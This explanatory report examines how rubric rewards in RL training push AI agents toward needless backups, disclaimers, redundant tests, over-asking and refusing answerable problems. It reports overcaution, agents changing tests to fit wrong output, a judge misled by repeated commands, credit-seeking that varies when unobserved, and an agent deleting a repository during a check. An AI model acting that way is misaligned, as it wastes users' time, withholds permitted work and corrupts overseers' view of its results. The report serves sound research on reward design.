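Developers often discourage extra steps indirectly, by limiting how many turns an agent may take or by deducting reward for length. A turn limit has no effect until the agent gets close to it. If the limit is 50 turns and renaming a file takes three, the agent can make a backup on the fourth without penalty. A database migration that needs 49 turns leaves only one turn for precautions. The limit therefore discourages precautions on long, complicated jobs but not on short, trivial ones.

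Length penalties have a different weakness, since the length of what an agent writes has little to do with how much time it takes up. A backup command may be 50 tokens (words or parts of words) long and run for ten minutes. A one-sentence confirmation request may interrupt the user for two minutes. If the penalty is 0.01 points per 1,000 tokens, the agent loses 0.0005 points for the backup command, and a credit of 0.1 points is 200 times as large.

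If the penalty for the extra step exceeded the credit for the backup, the agent would learn to skip the backup on the trivial task. Because advantages are divided by the spread of the rewards, even a tiny excess would turn the backup's advantage from +1 to −1, so step penalties are powerful but risky. If the penalty were the same on every task and the reward didn't account for losses, the agent would also learn to skip the backup on easy tasks with high stakes.

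The training tasks might also be mostly important ones, for which precautions are right. The rubric would then be more accurate on the tasks it scores, but the agent still wouldn't learn when precautions are unnecessary. If it handles only valuable data during training, it never gets a better score for leaving out a backup.

Reflection saw a habit spread in this way. In some of its practice tasks, a simulated user left out necessary information at the start, so the agent had to ask follow-up questions. After this training, the agent also asked unnecessary follow-up questions in other conversations, and the company had to add penalties to reduce them. So a habit can spread even when the original reward for it was justified. Reflection doesn't report how often the needless questions occurred, and the case involved questions rather than backups.

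### Varied training and strategies that pay everywhere

Developers train agents in many environments, such as code repositories, spreadsheets and customer-service systems. Recent theory suggests that this variety can strengthen a crude habit, even though it exposes the agent to situations where the habit doesn't fit.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 3, 2026) presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Teun van der Weij and colleagues, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested it on several training set-ups. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. One such strategy is reward seeking, where a model works out what will score well and does that.

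A simpler mathematical model in the blog post *Physics of RL* gives a similar result. In it, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at the start, provided the training is varied enough. A comment on the post adds an important condition, that what the AI model learns in one environment must carry over to the others.

Applying this prediction to precautions is an inference. Suppose an agent trains in 20 equal-sized environments whose rubrics all include the same item for making a backup. Repairing spreadsheet formulas well earns reward in one environment, or 5% of the training, while making a backup earns credit in all 20. Yang and colleagues describe the same problem with generic items such as "well-organized" in rubrics for written answers. When an item appears in many rubrics, training reinforces a shortcut that satisfies it on every prompt.

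If the credit for a backup depended on the stakes, varied training should favour checking what is at stake before deciding on a backup over following a fixed routine, because checking works across environments. With a flat credit, the agent gains nothing by checking, since it scores best by making the backup whatever it finds.

Under the framework, the agent might also learn to seek credit for precautions instead of acquiring a fixed habit. Both would produce needless backups during training. Researchers could tell them apart by giving the agent the same trivial task with and without signs that somebody will score its work. An agent seeking credit should make fewer backups when it expects no score, while a fixed habit should persist either way.

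## What training on presence items did to language models

The fullest evidence on how presence items affect a model comes from written answers rather than agent tasks. Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 12,519 medical questions and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science questions. Every question had its own rubric.

In each subject, Mahmoud and colleagues trained once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three still stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), which had no influence on the training, assessed the answers separately. This let the researchers distinguish two reasons why a score can rise without the answers getting better. The training judge may credit items that an answer doesn't meet, or the answer may meet them and still be worse because the rubric leaves out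 something that matters.

### Errors by the judge

Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the items that the training judge had newly begun to credit and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't trend upward. For two larger models trained on the medical questions with the weak judge, the share rose similarly, by about 25 percentage points, so the problem wasn't limited to a small model.

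In about a third of the mistaken credits, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a requirement. An agent's judge could make the same mistake by crediting a backup that copied only one of the two tables the agent was about to change. A more accurate judge would reject that incomplete backup but would still credit a needless one under a presence item.

### Gaps in the rubric

Gaps in the rubric were clearest in the medical model trained with the stronger judge. When the three panel models used the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%.

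The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities, again without the rubric. Completeness rose by 1.07 points, but conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85. The overall rating fell by 1.02. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

These ratings partly reflect the panel's instructions, which asked for a rating of conciseness and said that a long list with several errors should score below a shorter, fully accurate answer. A panel told to value thoroughness might have rated the trained model higher. But the panel's preferences can't easily explain the loss of accuracy and relevance.

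To look for a cause, Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 rubric items from 500 prompts by what the judge had to check. Presence items made up 90.2% of the weight. Absence items, which give credit when an answer avoids something such as a false statement or an invented requirement, made up 8.6%. During training, the satisfaction rate rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for presence items and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for absence items.

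With these weights, neglecting the absence items barely lowers a model's score. The gain on presence items added about 13.4 points out of 100, and the slip on absence items subtracted less than 0.2. Even if the trained model had failed every absence item, it would have lost only about 4.4 points compared with the original.

HealthBench's physician-written rubrics are less lopsided, with 76.1% of the weight on presence items and 22.5% on absence items. On HealthBench questions, the trained model's overall rating without a rubric fell by only 0.24 points, and conciseness by 1.38. This doesn't show that more balanced rubrics help, because the model was still trained on the other set and only the test questions changed. Testing that would require training a model on balanced rubrics.

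### Disclaimers and needless backups

The model improved most on items that required safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a healthcare provider before taking any action. Its answers satisfied 25.6% of these items before training and 60.4% afterwards. Disclaimers carried only 8.4% of the weight but accounted for more than a fifth of the rise in the total score. On items that required the model to know a specific fact, the rate rose by only 12.5 percentage points.

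A boilerplate disclaimer is the closest thing in a written answer to a needless backup. It guards against harm but doesn't advance the task. Someone who asks when children lose their first tooth learns nothing from being told to see a doctor. The model can attach the same sentence to any answer without judging whether the reader needs it, and a judge can spot it easily. If every rubric gives the disclaimer the same weight, it adds as much to the score of an answer about dry lips as to one about chest pain. Readers who see the warning under every answer may also stop noticing it.

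In the panel's view, the extra disclaimers didn't make the answers safer. The safety rating, which covered missing warnings as well as dangerous advice, fell from 5.76 to 5.61. The additional factual errors could explain that small drop, and the disclaimers may have made it smaller.

The comparison with backups is imperfect. Each rubric was specific to one question, so disclaimer items may have appeared mostly where a warning was needed. The figures also cover only the questions whose rubrics asked for a disclaimer, so they can't show whether the model began to give warnings when none was needed, which would be the equivalent of backing up a scratch file.

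Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary from run to run. Their case against presence items is also correlational. Among answers to the same question, those that satisfied more presence items tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), while absence items showed no such link. They didn't test the explanation directly by adding items that penalize padding or unneeded advice and training again.

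### Scoring items in groups

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports experiments that changed the reward. It blames adding up the item scores, because easy items can then make up for a missed critical one. A correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care may earn the same credit as a reminder to drink water, which is far easier to produce.

The researchers trained another small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical rubrics, with three runs for each main setting. They then scored it on HealthBench for coverage, using each question's own checklist, and for appropriateness, using separate criteria from physicians. One such criterion was that a referral to emergency care should be clear and not buried in text. Training on summed items raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the message "My baby has a fever," the trained model wrote more than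 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts a checklist of 20 to 30 items into two to five groups. An answer earns credit for a group only if it meets every item in it. Each group also has a failure clause, which names something that forfeits the credit, such as delaying urgent care. With this reward, appropriateness ended at 36.8 and coverage at 35.0. On a model twice the size, ProRubric raised appropriateness from 29.5 to 45.8.

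Both models still scored well below their untrained versions, which scored 54.1 and 62.5. DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote the groups and marked the answers, which might have favoured ProRubric. However, a judge model from another developer also placed the smaller ProRubric model above the one trained on summed items and below the untrained one.

Length alone doesn't explain the damage, because making the answers 42% shorter left appropriateness at 27.1. The effect also varied by subject. On a separate measure of appropriateness, training on summed items lowered scores by 28.9 points in medicine and 11.2 in science, but raised them by 16.0 on writing tasks.

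In one test, done before any training, the researchers edited the model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. When the item scores were summed, recommending an unwarranted high-risk medical test raised the reward by 0.3 points, less than the 1.1 points that a harmless paraphrase added. When the items were grouped but not reworded, the same recommendation lowered the reward by 1.4 points, and under the full ProRubric it lowered the reward by 5.8. The researchers attribute the larger penalty to the failure clauses, although ProRubric also rewords the items.

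They also tried changing the weights while still adding up the items. They tripled the weight of critical items, gave duplicates and formatting no weight, and turned the items that had rewarded needless tests into penalties. Appropriateness ended at 25.3, no better than before. The model may still have recommended fewer needless tests, since the appropriateness score doesn't count them separately. But only 2.6% of the items became these penalties, and the other items could easily outweigh them.

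Adding a single item worked better, raising appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 even with summed items. The item required the response to answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. This result supports Mahmoud and colleagues' suspicion that their rubrics left out something important. However, the new item closely matched what the physicians' criteria measure, and it carried as much weight as an average ProRubric group.

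Grouping alone would not stop an agent from making a backup that every rubric rewards, and it could entrench the habit. Suppose the rubric for renaming a scratch file groups the backup with "the file has its new name" and "nothing else changed". An agent that skips the backup would lose all ten points, rather than the two it would lose if the items were summed. According to the researchers' analysis, the expected reward for meeting an item in a group is proportional to the chance that the agent meets the rest of the group, and on a trivial task that chance is close to one.

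As with all-or-nothing scoring, the larger loss would push the agent more strongly towards making backups on tasks where some attempts fail. A failure clause that withholds credit when the agent backs up something worthless could reverse that push, but the judge would then have to know whether the backup protected anything of value.

### Dropping items at random

Yang and colleagues left the rubrics as they were but ignored a random share of the items at each training step. They ignored the same items for every answer to a question so that the scores remained comparable. They reasoned that a model can't rely on a shortcut that satisfies one item if that item often doesn't count.

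Researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics, using GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the model on questions outside the training set. Without dropout, the stronger judge's score for the largest medical model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%.

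Dropping about half the items made the decline smaller. Averaged over steps 400 to 600, the stronger judge's score for the largest model was 30.1% in medicine with dropout, compared with 28.2% without it, and 57.4% in science, compared with 50.4%. The peak scores hardly changed. In science, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600 with dropout, compared with 21.5 points without it.

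Yang and colleagues ran nearly every setting only once. In the one they repeated, a medical model with 4 billion parameters, two runs with the same dropout scored 23.1% and 26.2%. That 3.1-point gap is wider than the gain for the largest medical model, so that gain could be due to chance. The seven-point gain in science is more convincing.

Random dropping works less well when several items describe the same requirement in different words. If a rubric has three items about backups and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar items together, which raised the largest model's scores by a further 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science.

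Neither version would train away the habit of making a backup if every rubric rewards it. Attempts with a backup score higher when the item counts, and when the item is dropped, nothing rewards skipping the backup. Yang and colleagues' mathematics supports this. Before GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, dropout changes the scale of the average advantage but not its direction. On a trivial task where only the backup varies, dropping half the items would make the habit spread about half as fast.

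A small penalty for each step would change this, because skipping the backup would score higher whenever the item was missing. With half the items dropped, the incentives for and against making the backup would roughly cancel, both on trivial tasks and on easy, high-stakes tasks where the agent should make it. Yang and colleagues didn't test this combination.

### The nearest experiments on agents

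No published experiment appears to have trained an agent on both trivial and serious tasks using rubric items that reward precautions, then compared how often it took precautions on each. That experiment would directly test whether a rubric that ignores stakes produces needless checking. The closest experiments involve coding agents that repair real software, where checks are usually worthwhile.

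Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4AgenticRL*, rewarded a coding agent for completing each stage of its plan as well as for solving the task. For some of the stage goals, a model judge decided whether the agent had succeeded. The agent could mislead this judge, for example by running the same test command several times when a stage called for repeated attempts at a fix. The researchers therefore added a program that deducted reward for repeated or empty commands.

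After 30 steps of training without the deduction, the agent issued 66.8% more repeated commands than the untrained model. With the deduction, such commands almost disappeared. The agent trained without the deduction also used its tools 18.7% more often than the one trained with it, but solved fewer problems on SWE-bench Verified, a software repair test (49.4% versus 56.0%).

Wang and colleagues call the extra commands "ritualistic", but the agent ran them for the judge to see, not as real precautions. Still, the experiment shows how quickly rewarding the way an agent works can fill its record with useless steps.

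An agent's work can also improve while it is being rewarded for checking. In *Orchard*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026) put 85% of a rubric's weight on how well a coding agent verified its own repairs. The judge assessed the quality of the checks, including whether a test reproduced the bug and whether the agent responded to failures. During training, the average rubric score rose to 0.76, and the share of problems solved rose from about 60% to a peak of 70.3%. The rubric's contribution is uncertain, because a version trained without it, using test results and a larger model's guidance, solved 69.3%.

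In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on mathematics using only a judge's rating of its reasoning as the reward. The model's accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, rose to 44.0% and then fell to 2.4%, while its answers grew much longer and the judge's rating climbed to the maximum. When they instead rewarded correct answers and gave credit for sound reasoning only if the answer was correct, accuracy reached 51.3%, compared with a peak of 46.3% when they rewarded correctness alone.

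If only correct answers earn credit, a model can't earn it by presenting a failure well. But an agent that always succeeds at renaming a scratch file could still earn credit for making a needless backup.

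## Needless and uninformative checks by coding agents

Coding agents check their work constantly, mostly by running tests. Their behaviour in use can't show which rewards produced it, but it can help show how many checks are redundant because they repeat earlier ones, and how many of the rest could reveal an error if there were one.

### Tests repeated on unchanged code

*Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) looked for wasted effort in 1,200 runs, in which four agent configurations each attempted 300 repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified. One configuration was Claude Code with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model. The other three used Mini-SWE-Agent, a simple open-source agent program, with Sonnet 4.6, MiniMax-M3 or Qwen-3.5 Plus.

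One kind of waste was test re-execution, which means running the same test again without changing the code. If an agent ran a test several times between edits, the researchers treated the last time as potentially useful and counted the others as re-executions. Running the test with different display options still counted as repeating it.

Re-execution affected 49.67% of tasks for Claude Code and 83.00% for Mini-SWE-Agent with MiniMax-M3, the highest share. It accounted for 5.39% of the cost of an average task for MiniMax-M3 but only about 0.8% for Claude Code. Re-execution is therefore common but usually adds little to model fees. The researchers didn't count the time the tests took to run, which could matter more in a project with a slow test suite.

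In one task, Claude Code had to repair a bug in Django, a framework for building websites. It tried to run the relevant tests eight times with a command that doesn't work in Django's own repository. Each attempt failed with the same error, and the agent changed no code in between. It then looked at how the repository organizes its tests, found the right program to run them, and passed all 31. The eight failed attempts made up 3.19% of the task's cost. They were wasteful, but the agent wasn't rechecking a result it already had, because it hadn't yet managed to run the tests.

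### Why agents repeat tests

Hu and colleagues identified three common causes. One is that the agent doesn't know how a repository runs its tests, as in the Django case. Another is that the agent tries to get a clear signal from unclear output. While repairing SymPy, a mathematics library, MiniMax-M3 ran one test eight times within nine steps, filtering the output differently to find out why it failed. The failure turned out to be caused by the Python version rather than the repair.

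The remaining cause is stalled progress. In another Django task, Mini-SWE-Agent with Sonnet 4.6 made a change that broke one test. The agent recognized that the test expected the old behaviour, which the task required it to remove, but it couldn't decide whether it was allowed to update the test. It reran one group of tests 22 times and a single test 18 times, until it ran out of steps and failed the task.

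The researchers don't report how often each cause occurred, and they didn't study how the models were trained. Rewards for checking might contribute to re-execution, but the study doesn't show that they do. Repeated testing is evidence of ritual checking only if agents do it at nearly the same rate whether the stakes are high or low.

Hu and colleagues then wrote seven instructions to reduce waste and added them to the agents' prompts. For testing, they told the agents to find out how the repository runs its tests, to save the full output and search it instead of rerunning the test, and to try something different when repetition produced no new evidence. They tried the instructions on 200 further tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 100 from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark.

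Costs fell by 7.88% to 41.73% in six of the eight combinations of agent and benchmark and did not clearly change in the other two. Success rates stayed within normal variation except for Claude Code on SWE-bench Verified, where the rate dropped slightly, from 75.0% to 73.5%.

The drop in repeated tests can explain only part of the saving, because the instructions also covered reading files and writing scripts. The largest saving came from Mini-SWE-Agent with Sonnet 4.6, where re-execution had accounted for only 3.17% of the cost in the original runs. Re-execution fell in six of the eight agent-model combinations and rose in two.

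Telling an agent not to repeat tests may not be enough to stop it. The researchers also had the models write guidance based on their past runs. Claude Code's guidance included an instruction to run each test command once per state of the code, yet re-execution rose by 13% on one benchmark and 25% on the other. These counts vary considerably from run to run, so the increases could be due to chance, but the instruction didn't eliminate the behaviour.

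### Work after the tests pass

Counting only re-executions misses some redundant checks, because an agent can also write a new test for something it has already tested. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) measured everything agents did after their own tests first passed. They replayed recorded runs and, after each command, scored the code with tests the agents never saw.

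After its first passing test, the model Qwen3.6-27B ran about 18 more commands, mostly for more tests, new test scripts and cleanup. In mini-SWE-agent, this extra work made up 42% of the cost of the runs, and 80 to 87% of the runs ended with the same code that had passed the first time. The share was 66% in SWE-agent, a more elaborate program with a review step before submission. Here too, training rewards aren't the only explanation for the checking, since mini-SWE-agent's prompt includes an instruction to test unusual cases before finishing.

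A test that leads to no changes may still have been worth running, because it could have found a fault. It is better to judge the extra work by what would have happened without it. In 386 new runs in mini-SWE-agent, stopping once the tests had passed twice on the same code would have saved 23% of the cost and lowered the success rate by 1.0 percentage point. The researchers couldn't rule out a true loss of more than two points.

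Whether continuing helped also depended on the agent. In SWE-agent, Qwen3.6-27B changed its code after passing in 40% of the runs that the rule would have stopped, and stopping early lowered the success rate by 2.8 points. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later changes broke correct code more often than they repaired faulty code, so stopping early helped.

### How often checks catch mistakes

Even a check that isn't redundant may be unable to reveal a mistake. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied ten agents on TerminalBench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, with three runs of each task. Model judges identified when in each run the agent first had a complete solution, and recorded whether the agent then checked it and what the check showed. The researchers rebuilt these first solutions and scored them with the benchmark's own tests.

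The agents checked 99.53% of their first solutions, although the basic prompt didn't tell them to. When a check indicated an error, the solution was wrong 92.65% of the time. But the agents detected only 61.43% of wrong solutions, and only 51.52% of the solutions that passed their checks were correct. Passing was still some evidence that a solution was correct, because only about 32% of all first solutions were.

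Detecting an error prevents a loss only if the agent can repair it, and the agents repaired 49.36% of the errors they detected. If the loss is a failed task, multiplying each agent's detection rate by its repair rate estimates d, the share of the expected loss that a precaution prevents. The estimates average about 0.29 and range from 0.16 for Qwen3.5-9B to 0.41 for Claude Opus 4.8.

Even these weak checks were useful, because about two-thirds of first solutions were wrong. Average accuracy rose from 32% for first solutions to 57% by the end of the run. Checking nearly every solution is sensible when tasks are this difficult, and the same agent might check far less often on easy tasks with little at stake.

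Stronger models were not better at detecting their own mistakes. GPT-5.5 detected 49.60% of its wrong first solutions, while the much weaker Qwen3.5-9B detected 69.75%. This may be because a stronger model avoids the obvious mistakes, and those that remain are harder to find. GPT-5.5 was far better at repairing them, with a success rate of 75.46% compared with 23.65% for Qwen3.5-9B.

### Tests that pass on wrong code

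In *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) measured whether a check could reveal the bug an agent was supposed to repair. They recorded the checks that GPT-5.6 Sol ran during 110 repair tasks, then ran the same checks on the original, faulty code, because a test that passes on that code can't show that the bug is gone.

Of the 2,548 passing checks that Xu and Wu could compare, 46.0% gave no evidence that the agent had repaired the bug. In 23.8% of ordinary runs, the agent submitted its work with passing checks, none of which gave such evidence. They illustrate the problem with a function that formats dates incorrectly for some countries. If the agent tests only whether the function returns text, the test passes both before and after the repair.

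A test that passes on both the faulty and the repaired code can still show that the repair hasn't broken something else. It becomes a problem when the agent treats it as proof that the bug is gone. Xu and Wu told the agent when its test had also passed on the faulty code. Compared with a general reminder to reconsider the evidence, this reduced the share of runs without relevant evidence by 7.8 percentage points, but it didn't detectably change how many bugs the agent repaired.

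A test can also pass on wrong code because the agent made the same mistake in the test and the code. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, asked agents to write finite element code, which calculates how a structure deforms by dividing it into small pieces. Model judges then classified the weaknesses in the agents' own checks for 249 submissions that had failed the researchers' tests. One submission could have several weaknesses.

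| Weakness | Share of failed submissions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests left out relevant cases | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested only a regular cube, and its code failed on a distorted shape |
| The checks were too general | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 confirmed properties such as symmetry, but its code also failed on a distorted shape |
| The code and the reference answer shared an error | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misread a material property in the same way in both |
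| The agent changed the test to fit the result | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected value with one that matched its wrong output |
| The agent changed the code after testing it | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna introduced an error after its tests had passed |
| The test accepted almost any answer | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the movement it was measuring |

These shares cover only failed submissions, so they don't show how often agents with correct code made equally weak checks. The classifications are also approximate, because the three initial judges agreed completely on 104 of the 249 cases and a fourth model decided the others.

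The most common weaknesses are in what the agents chose to test, which is hard to judge from a test's form. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026), which looked at open-source projects, classified 14.3% of the assertions in agents' tests as weak, compared with 11.9% in people's tests. An assertion is the line that states what must be true, and a weak one might check only that a value exists or has the right type. Kimi K3's test of the material property could have required an exact number and still passed, because the number came from the same misreading.

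Repeating a test like that, or writing more tests from the same misreading, wouldn't reveal the error. Hamdi and colleagues therefore tried having the code tested by a second agent that couldn't read the source code or the first agent's conversation. In one case, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote code that matched a known solution almost exactly. GPT-6 Astra then tested it with other loads and shapes, which led Fable to find and correct two errors.

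When Astra wrote the code and Fable tested it, the estimated chance that three attempts at a task would all succeed was 88.8%. That chance was 68.8% when Astra wrote the code alone in a single response, and 79.4% when Fable did. The researchers didn't test either model working alone with the ability to run and revise its code, so part of the improvement may have come from that ability rather than the separate tester.

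### Why counting checks is misleading

A rubric item that gives credit if the agent "verified its solution before submitting" would give full credit to nearly all of these checks, because it only requires that a check took place. The judge would see that Kimi K3 had written a test, run it and passed. To notice the error shared by the test and the solution, the judge would have to work out the correct answer itself.

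Luo and colleagues' judges used a similarly broad rule, which counted an agent as having checked its work even if it had only confirmed that a file existed. Under that rule, almost every run in their study would earn credit for checking, including those with wrong solutions. A reward that every run earns has no effect on training, so it gives the agent no reason to write better tests.

One of the two agent programs that Hamdi and colleagues used had a submission rule with the same weakness. The rule accepted code only if the agent had run something and the latest command had finished without an error, but it didn't check that the agent had run the version it submitted. Of the 15 failed submissions in which an agent changed its code after testing, 14 came from this program.

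An agent can run too many checks that are also too weak. Suppose an agent tests only whether a faulty date function returns text, and runs the test five times without changing the code. Four of the runs are redundant, and none could have revealed the bug. Another agent runs one test that fails on the faulty code and passes after the repair. Counting checks makes the first agent look five times as careful, while a grading item that records only whether an agent ran a check gives both the same credit.

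The number of tests an agent writes also seems to be a poor predictor of whether it will succeed. Xu and Wu cite *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026), which compared six models on SWE-bench Verified. The models wrote tests about as often in failed runs as in successful ones, and prompting them to write more or fewer made no detectable difference to the outcome.

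Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, found that who checks the work can matter more than how much checking is done. They tried 17 ways of adding checks to seven coding models. On tasks from Terminal-Bench, refusing to accept an agent's finished work and telling it to continue raised accuracy by 2.1 to 6.0 percentage points, at 1.60 to 1.76 times the original cost. Having a separate model review the work raised accuracy by 5.9 to 9.5 points, at 1.13 to 1.25 times the original cost.

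Extra checking sometimes did harm. In one case, an instruction to verify its work led Qwen3.7-Max to delete a repository so that it could run another test. This removed a component the task required, so the agent failed a task it had passed without the instruction.

A high number of checks also doesn't mean that an agent checked all of its work. In the same study, agents followed only 6.2 to 13.6% of their file-editing turns with a recognizable check before the next edit or the end of the run. One later test can cover several edits, so the other edits may still have been checked. But an agent could reach a high count by rerunning one test many times without ever testing another part of its work.

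Developers can identify redundant checks by comparing those made on the same version of the code, and uninformative ones by running each check on code known to be wrong. A rubric item could apply the second method by giving credit only for a test that fails before the repair and passes after it. This would exclude the test that only confirms the date function returns text, but it would still give the same credit for testing a spelling correction as for testing a change to a payment system.

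## Handing too many decisions back to the user

An agent over-asks when the expected benefit of a question doesn't justify interrupting the user. Unlike a needless test, over-asking takes up the user's time. It is also harder to spot than a repeated test, because each question seems considerate by itself, and whether it was worthwhile depends on what the agent could have found out without asking and what the user would have answered.

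### Information, permission and reassurance

An agent can ask the user for missing information, for permission or for reassurance.

Suppose a user tells an agent to email a contract to Chen, and the address book lists two people of that name. If nothing else indicates which one the user means, the agent has to ask. But if only one of them has exchanged emails about the contract, the agent can find that out in seconds, and the question isn't worth the user's time.

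An agent may know exactly what to do, and may even be able to predict the user's answer, but still need to ask because the decision belongs to the user. This applies to spending money, publishing a page or deleting a colleague's files. The user can also give permission in advance. If the user has said "delete the three old branches", the agent has permission to delete those three and doesn't need to ask again about each one.

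An agent is asking for reassurance when it checks with the user despite already having the information and permission it needs. For example, it may ask whether to go ahead with renaming a file after the user has told it to. The answer is nearly always yes, so the question is rarely worth asking. It is worth asking before an irreversible action if the user may have made a mistake, such as typing the name of the live database instead of the test one. Confirming then takes seconds and may save days of work.

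An agent can ask the same question for different reasons. When it asks "Shall I delete this folder?", it is asking for permission if the user never mentioned the folder, but for reassurance if the user specified it a minute ago.

### Why asking is easy to reward

A model judge can tell that an agent asked a question more easily than it can tell whether the question was needed, and the same is true of backups. Whether a question was needed depends on the earlier conversation, the files the agent could have opened and the user's probable answer. A rubric item such as "confirmed the plan with the user before making changes" doesn't require the judge to assess any of this, and an agent can satisfy it with one sentence on any task.

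Asking also moves the blame for a bad outcome to the user. If an agent deletes the wrong folder without asking, the judge will probably treat that as a serious fault. If the user approved the deletion first, the judge may decide that the agent acted properly, even if the agent's question gave the user no way to notice the mistake.

Suppose a rubric deducts four points for a damaging action that nobody approved, and nothing for a question. If one action in 100 would do damage, asking first saves the agent an average of 0.04 points per action. Asking would still raise its average score slightly if only one action in a million did damage.

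In many training set-ups, a second language model plays the user. It replies at once, however many questions the agent asks, and has a clear description of what the user wants. A question can therefore improve the result with no downside, which is seldom true when the user is a person busy with something else.

Training can also teach an agent to ask too few questions. If the reward depends only on finishing the task and nobody is available to answer, an agent that stops to ask will fail, so it learns to guess. This gives developers good reason to reward questions, as Reflection did before its agent began to ask needless follow-ups.

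### When holding back costs nothing

Some researchers have rewarded questions without penalizing unnecessary ones. In *SpeakRL*, Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to ask clarifying questions while booking trains, hotels and restaurants. A model judge gave 1 point for a good question and 0 for a poor question or none. A separate format reward gave another point for reasoning followed by a question, and at most partial credit if either was missing. A poor question could therefore score higher than no question.

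The training conversations gave the model little reason not to ask questions. Acikgoz and colleagues wrote roughly 25,000 of them around ambiguous requests and kept only those in which the agent completed the task by asking. The model was prompted to decide whether a question was necessary, but it received no extra reward for correctly deciding not to ask.

The trained model did not get stuck asking questions. In tests with a simulated user, its success rate rose from 25.6% to 46.2%, while the average conversation shrank from 8.1 turns to 5.8. A model that asked about everything would probably have taken longer. However, unfinished conversations could continue for up to 20 turns, so completing more tasks would shorten the average by itself. The researchers didn't count how many questions were unnecessary.

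Late in training, the model's reasoning included a plan to "ensure everything is clear to avoid any mix-ups". Acikgoz and colleagues present this as an improvement over its earlier habit of deciding too soon that it had enough information. But the same plan would apply to any booking, even one where nothing was unclear. They acknowledge that their reward doesn't penalize excessive questions, which in other settings could encourage an agent to ask long or repetitive ones.

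An experiment on declining to answer shows the effect of such a penalty more clearly. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, about 30% of which had no answer. One problem asked for the value of x² + y without defining y. On unanswerable problems, the model earned 0.3 points for replying "I don't know" and another 0.7 for correctly explaining what was missing. On answerable problems, it earned 1 point for the right answer and nothing for a wrong one. The researchers varied the penalty for declining an answerable problem, then tested the models on a broader set of questions.

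| Training | Declined answerable questions | Answered them correctly | Declined unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 48.8% | 9.4% |
| No penalty | 36.2% | 46.1% | 82.4% |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 22.8% | 57.1% | 63.9% |
| Penalty of 1 | 20.4% | 57.2% | 68.1% |

Without a penalty, the model declined nearly twice as many answerable questions as before training. It got about 72% of the questions it attempted right, the same as with the full penalty, so the extra refusals didn't screen out its mistakes. Most of them replaced correct answers. However, the penalty also made the model decline fewer of the questions that had no answer.

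Declining an answerable problem never earned credit, even in the version without a penalty. The model could still learn to decline such problems because it can't always tell which problems have an answer. Suppose a problem has a 50% chance of being answerable, and the model would solve it 40% of the time if it were. Attempting it earns an average of 0.2 points. Declining earns an average of 0.5 if the model can always explain what is missing, but a full one-point penalty for declining answerable problems reduces that average to zero.

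Declining to answer and deferring to a user both let a model avoid a mistake by leaving the difficult part to somebody else. The model in this experiment also had to say what was missing, much as an agent does when it asks for information. But a refusal ends the attempt, whereas an agent can continue once the user answers its question. An agent can also search for missing facts with its tools, which this model couldn't do.

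Liang and colleagues deliberately left out unclear requests, the kind a user could most easily clarify. They also scored a wrong answer no lower than an unpenalized refusal, whereas an agent's mistake can destroy files. The experiment is good evidence that models overuse a way of holding back when it carries no penalty, but the increase may be much larger or smaller for agents that ask questions.

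### Asking when nothing is unclear

Measuring over-asking requires clear requests as well as ambiguous ones. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) used both kinds of questions about financial tables. An ambiguous question might leave out the year when the table lists amounts for 2018 and 2019. Before answering, the model could ask a simulated user who knew which year was meant.

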